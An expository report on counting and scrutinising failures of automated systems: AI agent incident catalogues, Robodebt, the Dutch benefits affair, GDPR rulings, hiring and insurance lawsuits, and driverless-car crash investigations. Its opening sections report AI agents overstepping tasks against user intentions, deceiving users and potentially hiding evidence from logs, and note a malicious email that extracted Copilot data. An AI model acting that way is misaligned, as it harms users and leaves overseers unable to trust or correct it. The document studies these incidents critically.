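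The centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded 158 cases in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented the July figure as a record, but the paper had counted 319 cases in the month to 12 March. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the monthly count halved between March and June and then nearly doubled in July, so whether incidents appear to be rising or falling depends on which months are compared.

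### Smaller catalogues and what they miss

Two other collections cover fewer cases in more detail. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception, and it found elements of both in 25 cases. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. This last finding is only partly reassuring, because an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to be catalogued.

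*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. It is hosted by Enkrypt AI, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject. Most usefully, the registry separates actual harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. For example, it counts the malicious email that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot as a demonstration, because no customer is known to have been harmed. A database that mixes the two will show more "incidents" whenever security researchers test more products.

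Developers can see far more incidents than any of these collections record. In September 2026 the news site Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly. Parekh (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Marcus (2026), in a critical commentary on the same report, acknowledges that most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The figure suggests that the public catalogues hold a small and unrepresentative sample of what agents do against instructions, though it isn't comparable with a count of harmful incidents.

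Incident counts also depend on who is looking. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models compromised another company's systems during a security test in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. The number of known incidents rose because people searched for them, and some had presumably happened well before the search.

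Outside scrutiny produces incident reports as well as responding to them. This complicates the claim that autonomy drives scrutiny, which treats incidents as the cause and scrutiny as the effect. A government that funds an observatory will get more recorded cases, and a newspaper that covers the cases will encourage readers to report their own. Recorded incidents and investigations could therefore rise together because incidents prompt scrutiny, because scrutiny produces reports, or both.

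### From counts to rates

To tell whether agents fail more often for a given amount of work, researchers need to know how much work agents do. The best public evidence on this is indirect. *How are AI Agents used?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool here is software that connects a model to something outside it, such as a file system or a website. The researchers found the tools by monitoring public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, currently the main standard for such connections.

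They divided the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, for instance by changing files. Digital Watch's *Software development dominates AI agent tool usage* describes a growing shift towards tools that can act directly. This is decent evidence that agents have become able to do more, but weaker evidence that people supervise them less, because a user can still require approval before an agent uses any tool. Use of published tools may also vary widely, from none at all to millions of runs.

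User counts have a similar weakness, although they can show how fast exposure changes. Matias and Zhang report that Muse, an agent system Meta released in September 2026, quickly passed four million users. If new users had problems as often as earlier users did, incidents would multiply even if the agent were just as reliable as before.

Computing power could be a broader measure, since every step an agent takes uses some. Suppose, for illustration, that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grows 4.6-fold a year.

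That assumption makes it possible to turn the rise in *Scheming in the wild* into a very rough rate. The midpoints of the paper's first and last months are about four months apart. At a steady 4.6-fold a year, the growth in capacity over four months would be

4.6^(4/12) ≈ 1.66

Cases rose 4.9-fold over the same four months, so the number of cases per unit of capacity rose by a factor of

4.9 / 1.66 ≈ 2.9

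On these assumptions, growth in capacity explains part of the increase, but cases still nearly tripled relative to capacity. Wider use could explain the whole increase only if use had grown 4.9-fold in four months, a rate of about 118-fold a year. Growth that fast is implausible for AI as a whole but quite possible for a single product such as OpenClaw, which came out only in November 2025. A few new products could dominate the posts on X.

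The calculation is only an illustration. Chips can stand idle or run ordinary chatbots, so capacity does not measure how much autonomous systems are used. The 4.6-fold growth rate is an assumption, and capacity may have grown faster or slower during the four months the paper compares. The division also does not correct for changes in what people choose to post.

The observatory's later figures show how fragile the result is. Cases fell from 319 in the month to 12 March to 306 in July 2026. If capacity kept growing at the same steady pace, it would have grown about 1.8-fold in that time, and cases per unit of capacity would have fallen by nearly half. That fall could suggest that agents became safer, just as the earlier number could suggest that they became more dangerous. The counting method may have changed between the paper and the observatory's summer figures, which is another reason to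 be cautious about both conclusions.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that calculating an incident rate would require the number of interactions in which an agent could have broken its instructions but did not. Driverless-car operators can count miles, but the closest equivalent for agents is in developers' logs, which outsiders generally cannot see.

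## Public inquiries and court cases on automated decisions about people

Public inquiries and courts examine far fewer failures than the incident databases record, but they can obtain evidence the databases rarely contain. A royal commission can demand a government department's legal advice, and a judge can order an insurer to hand over its staff training material. Most of the best-known cases concern ethical rather than safety failures.

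### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that claimed money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits declared every fortnight with the tax office's record of what each employer had paid them over the year. If the two did not match, the system sent the person a request to explain the difference, sometimes for work done several years earlier. When someone did not reply or could not find old payslips, the software spread the annual total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and recalculated the benefit from the result.

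Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job, earns nothing and properly claims a benefit for the other half. The year has 26 fortnights, so the person earned 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000 in total, and the average is

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The average therefore shows A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefit, when the person had none. To see what this does to the debt, suppose that the benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. (The real rules were more complicated.) The person was entitled to the full A$600, but the software would calculate

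600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200

It would treat the other A$400 as an overpayment. Over 13 fortnights, someone who owed nothing would get a bill for A$5,200.

Income averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the later inquiry, explains that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

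Critics noticed the problem early. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalls warning about it in 2017 and thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that". The scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that several oversight agencies held inquiries and that a tribunal repeatedly struck down the use of averaging. The department continued the scheme anyway. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions and the department did not appeal against them, so each successful challenge cleared one person's debt but set no precedent for others.

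The scheme ended after legal aid lawyers took test cases to the Federal Court. In the first, the department cancelled the claimant's debt, which left the court with little to decide. In the second, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It later agreed to refund or cancel the debts and to pay A$112 million to settle a class action.

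In August 2022, a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. A royal commission can compel documents and testimony, and Holmes used both powers heavily. The government produced more than 958,000 documents and the commission heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The documents included internal legal advice from 2014 that the proposed averaging did not comply with the law. No claimant could have found this by examining a debt notice. The advice showed that the problem was more than a calculation error, because officials had reason to think the scheme unlawful before it began.

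In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) records that the commission also criticised two outside reviewers, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the privacy regulator. The Ombudsman had investigated in 2017 without settling whether averaging was lawful, and the commission found that officials had misled the investigation. Outside scrutiny therefore existed for most of the scheme's life but was too weak to stop the scheme.

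The inquiry into the robodebt scheme made 57 recommendations, including the creation of a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. In a sealed chapter of its report, the inquiry referred individuals for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the people referred to it, then reversed its decision in February 2025. That September the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

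Matthias's responsibility gap concerns machines that learn, so it does not arise here. The formula was fixed, and anyone who worked through an example by hand could have predicted the false debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious error in their childcare benefit claims. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and for years those who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the benefit for the entire year. A family that had received €10,000 might have to repay all of it over a few hundred euros of missing receipts. Many families got into severe debt.

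From 2013 the authority also used a risk-scoring model, trained on past cases to predict which applications were likely to contain errors. It gave each new application a score between 0 and 1, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International, which studied the model in 2021, found that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they had no way to check the grounds for suspicion when they reviewed a family's papers.

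Parents began contesting their cases long before the affair became national news. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to about 300 families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman criticised this in a 2017 report, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws pursued the story from 2018 with help from a few members of parliament. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

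A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. Its report the next month, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee also blamed parliament for passing a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later. A broader parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that all three branches of the state had failed people, and warned that the same could happen again.

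The Dutch Data Protection Authority examined only the tax authority's handling of personal data. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality data, including in the risk model, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. These fines are the best evidence that the software itself treated people unfairly.

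The government's resignation is weaker evidence because people made the decisions, even though the model chose whom to examine. Both the Eindhoven investigation and the all-or-nothing repayment rule relied on human judgement. A ministry without an algorithm could have ruined families under the same law. Automation probably made the suspicion less visible and spread it more widely, while the repayment rule caused most of the financial damage.

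A second Dutch case concerned SyRI, a government system that linked records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state before any claimant had shown that the software had harmed them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

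The state had refused to disclose SyRI's risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters could adapt if they knew them. The judges said they therefore could not verify the state's description of how SyRI worked. People also could not defend themselves against a risk report, since the law did not require the state to tell them that one existed. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the lack of transparency enough to strike down the legislation, without a finding on how often SyRI was wrong. The government did not appeal.

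### The right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, usually with a right to have a person intervene. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

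A company could try to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to another company. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weightings secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the bank made the decision. Had the argument succeeded, only the bank would have had to give the applicant an explanation, and it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

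The EU Court of Justice closed this gap in 2023. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Article 22 can still apply even if a bank employee signs every refusal. The test depends on how the lender uses the score, so outsiders need evidence about the lender's practice as well as the software.

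In February 2025, the court addressed what the explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that the customer's credit score was good. According to the Maltese regulator IDPC (2025), the customer complained to the data protection authority, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by explaining too little. The parties then disagreed about how much more Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

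In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union says that an explanation of an automated credit assessment must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and a complex formula is not enough. It could, for example, tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that objects that this would reveal trade secrets must give the material to the authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

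This is probably the most useful kind of explanation for an individual customer. It is less useful for finding discrimination, because each applicant can be told correctly that a higher income would have changed the result, even if the system treats one group worse overall.

### Who answers for the software

Small claims cases can settle questions of responsibility quickly. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, kept a screenshot of the reply and asked the airline to refund the difference.

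Air Canada refused, and argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. In February 2024 Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

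*Moffatt* concerns wrong information, so it is only loosely comparable with a refused benefit or with later lawsuits over harmful chatbot conversations. The ruling also does not bind other courts. But it supports the deflationists, who think existing law can deal with machines' mistakes, because Rivers applied the ordinary law on careless statements and did not need to know how the chatbot worked.

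Responsibility is harder to establish when one company builds the software and hundreds of others use it. Workday, a US firm, sells recruitment software that employers can use to compare and rank applicants. CXM (2026) reports that Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it and received only rejections, often within minutes, which Mobley took as a sign that no human had looked at the applications. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because a simple filter set by an employer, such as one checking for a required licence, could also reject someone within minutes.

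Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The main legal theory is disparate impact, which applies when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. The court held in 2024 that Workday could still count as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that this holding relied heavily on how automated the software was and how much decision-making authority it had. Mobley would have had a much weaker case against the maker of a tool that only stored applications.

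Later rulings have mostly gone the applicants' way:

- In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim together.
- In March 2026 it rejected Workday's argument, reported by HR Dive, that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no protection against disparate impact.
- In June it let claims under California law proceed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain. Under that law Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf.
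- In July it refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Job applicants suing Workday asked for class status in September, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the group bringing age discrimination claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

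Workday's arguments, summarised from the filings in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show how hard this kind of harm is to prove. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 at all. Applicants report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But these matching reports don't show that the features were harmless. A proper test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers with and without each feature. Workday also says that the data disclosed in the case contain no ages, which would rule out this comparison.

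Federal scrutiny has meanwhile declined, although the software is no less automated than before. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US regulator for job discrimination, supported Mobley earlier in the case and cited guidance that it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using the disparate impact theory. Private plaintiffs can continue without the regulator, and New York City separately requires audits of some hiring tools.

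### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. The insurer UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days, and the family paid for nearly a year of further care until Lokken died. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes how the disputed algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, also cites internal documents with a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, which staff risked discipline for missing.

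Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, after an investigation by the medical news site STAT. They allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm in place of doctors. The company denies this, and a spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said the tool does not make coverage decisions. If the 1% target was real and managers enforced it, a human signature on a refusal would be weak evidence that a human had made the decision.

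The "90% error rate" that news stories often report for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. These results don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Potter also reports that across all private Medicare plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. High reversal rates are therefore common in this market and can't by themselves show that an algorithm is at fault.

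*Minnesota judge* (Hilton, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the court dismissed several claims, including negligence and unfair insurance practices. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's coverage documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. An insurer that had promised nothing about human review might have had these claims dismissed too.

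Because those claims survived, the plaintiffs could get access to company records. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers wanted it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also produce records from its internal AI review board and documents on how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. It can withhold the source code, data and rules. The EU court reached a similar compromise in the Dun & Bradstreet case, but for a different reason. The Minnesota judge did not think the code was relevant to a broken promise about doctors.

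The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth, the firm behind the algorithm. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but the insurer adopted naviHealth's services and algorithm together, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the software.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care. In May 2026, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December for the plaintiffs to seek class status and a trial-ready date of December 2027. Both dates may slip because the judge has since told the parties to propose new deadlines, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September. The judge also allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices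 that a regulator has approved, so the case may depend partly on how the government approves premiums. The defence responds to the argument in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) that customers overpaid for insurance because they did not get the human review they had bought.

### Delegation and scale

In these cases, the amount of scrutiny did not depend on how sophisticated the software was. Robodebt used division and subtraction, yet it led to a royal commission. The Dutch risk model could learn from data, but the parliamentary committee was at least as concerned with a repayment rule that officials applied themselves.

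Robodebt also allows a rough comparison of debt checks before and after automation. Before 2015, officials sometimes averaged incomes, but a person usually looked at the case and could ask an employer for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. In late 2016, after automation, the department was sending out about 20,000 notices a week, a roughly fiftyfold increase in volume. The arithmetic stayed much the same, but the human check largely disappeared, and public anger followed within months.

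The new scheme also made recipients prove that they did not owe money, and the government was counting on large savings, so it is impossible to say how much of the reaction was due to automation alone. But the comparison supports a limited version of the claim that autonomy drives scrutiny. Software that acts without anyone approving each decision can turn an occasional mistake into hundreds of thousands of similar ones, and that many affected people are hard to ignore. The comparison does not support the idea that more capable AI attracts more scrutiny, because the software in Robodebt could do very little.

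### Years between complaint and review

| Case | Early complaint or warning | Outside ruling or report | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Heavy public criticism, end of 2016 | Federal Court orders, November 2019; Royal Commission report, July 2023 | About 3 years; about 6½ years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Eindhoven families lose payments, 2014 | Parliamentary report, December 2020 | About 6 years |
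| Air Canada | Moffatt asks for a refund, November 2022 | Tribunal decision, February 2024 | 15 months |
| Workday | Mobley's complaint to the federal regulator, June 2021 | No ruling on discrimination by late 2026 | More than 5 years so far |
| UnitedHealth | Lawsuit, November 2023 | No ruling on the algorithm's role by late 2026 | 3 years so far |

*Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) gives the date of Mobley's first complaint. Large lawsuits are slow whatever they are about, so automation may not have caused the delays in the two American cases. The public-sector delays are more revealing, because Australian and Dutch officials carried on for years despite complaints, critical reports and court or tribunal cases. Moffatt's claim moved fastest, probably because it concerned one small sum and Moffatt already had the decisive evidence.

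These delays make it risky to judge current systems by current cases. The inquiries that reported in the early 2020s examined software from the 2010s, and an AI agent that began refusing claims in 2026 might not face a full public inquiry until the 2030s.

These cases all reached a court or an inquiry, so they are a poor sample of automated decisions. Cases are more likely to get that far when the harm affected many people in the same way, left a paper trail and attracted lawyers or campaigners. The sample leaves out unfair decisions that people never challenged, automated systems that worked well, and unfair decisions that officials made without software. It therefore cannot show how often automated decisions are unfair, or whether they attract more scrutiny than officials' decisions when they are unfair.

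Deployers can also influence which cases reach a ruling by settling a claim or dropping a debt beforehand, as the Australian department did in the first Robodebt test case. To challenge an automated decision, people also need to know that software was involved. Robodebt's victims received a letter with a figure they could dispute, but a job applicant who hears nothing back may never learn whether a program ranked the application, a recruiter rejected it or nobody opened it.

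## Crash reports and investigations of driverless vehicles

Outsiders know more about the failures of driverless cars than about those of any other autonomous system. In the United States, companies must report many crashes within days, and crashes can be counted per mile driven, while AI agents lack a comparable measure of exposure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of both the industry and its regulator, can also spend months reconstructing a single crash.

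### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's own data:

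| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an "other" object; the system predicts it will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, soon predicted to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, now partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around her |
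| 1.2 | A bicycle directly ahead; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, including the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they relied on the safety driver in an emergency. But the system didn't warn the driver when the delay began, and the car traveled about 60 feet during it.

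Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results probably overstate the braking's effectiveness somewhat, since Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

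Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named the failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to the crash. The test division had no safety department, had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and rarely checked the in-car video that would have shown a driver using a phone. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB described the long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation.

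A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and only Vasquez was prosecuted. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. This looks much like Elish's moral crumple zone, although Vasquez had real control and was breaking a clear rule about phones. The NTSB's investigation, unlike the prosecution, traced the distraction to decisions by Uber's managers.

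The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law prevents people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and Uber gave investigators extensive data. The NTSB's main weakness is that it can only recommend changes. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing driverless cars on public roads. The NTSB's covering letter (2019) said it "would appreciate a response within 90 days". NHTSA replied, but its 2021 reporting order covers crashes, not safety assessments. Some researchers now want a similar investigative body for AI.

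### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

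Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they began meeting regulators the next morning. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing that part of the video. It attributed the omission to poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, rather than to a plan to deceive them. The firm had some incentive to go easy on Cruise, but its report was still quite damaging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

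California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It gave both reasons: the cars were unsafe, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

- California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, collected $112,500 over the incomplete disclosure.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports.
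- The Department of Justice obtained a $500,000 criminal fine after Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

These fines, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them, not for the dragging itself. The crash also led to a recall of 950 cars and a settlement with the pedestrian that was reportedly worth at least $8 million. The permit suspension probably hurt Cruise more than the fines did, and it is impossible to know whether the DMV would have acted so firmly if Cruise had been candid. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

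Some of this scrutiny was therefore a response to concealment, which can happen with any product. But autonomy made Cruise's account more important, because no driver was in the car to describe what it did and Cruise held most of the evidence.

### The federal reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It covers Level 2 driver assistance, which requires a person to keep watching the road, and automated driving systems at Levels 3 to 5. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash at any of these levels if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

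The rules are stricter for automated driving systems. Their makers and operators also have five days to report a crash after which a vehicle needs towing. Each month they must report less serious crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. They must also report crashes that caused less damage if their vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck something. NHTSA explains in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the extra requirements reflect the higher level of automation. This is unusually direct evidence that autonomy can increase scrutiny, because the regulator deliberately asks for more information when no human is driving.

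In June 2025, NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order. It ended the one-day reporting deadline for the most serious crashes, introduced a $1,000 property-damage threshold and eliminated most duplicate reports. Companies also no longer have to report a crash involving a Level 2 driver-assistance system if the only serious consequence was that a vehicle was towed. NHTSA estimates that the changes will reduce paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Because fewer crashes must now be reported, a lower total after the change would not by itself show that the cars had become safer.

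Comparisons between systems can be just as misleading. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will report about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 driver assistance. But the two groups have different reporting rules, and robotaxi operators receive detailed data from their cars almost immediately, whereas the manufacturer of a privately owned Level 2 car may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. The Level 2 count therefore misses some crashes, possibly including serious ones.

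Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so their crash reports alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. Some commenters on the order asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage and near misses. The agency declined in May 2026, citing the extra burden, and said it had not designed the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It uses the reports to decide what to investigate, and can demand mileage data once it opens an investigation.

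The order was used for its intended purpose in a case involving Avride, another developer of driverless cars. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency opened an investigation in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, in which cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for them. All 16 cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. No one had been seriously hurt, so fairly minor crashes were enough to prompt the recall.

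### Waymo's failures without crashes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Much of its recent trouble with regulators came from incidents in which its cars broke a rule or entered a dangerous place without hitting anything, which the order doesn't cover.

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights to let children on or off. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded another six. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall in December.

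The update seems not to have fixed the problem. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had been adequate. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo said the update was complete. A software recall can reach a whole fleet quickly, but outsiders still need to check whether it works.

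In May 2026, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and parts of Texas after heavy rain left at least one driverless car stranded in floodwater. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classifies this as a hazard because there were no reports of injury or damage. That year, Waymo also issued a recall over flooding.

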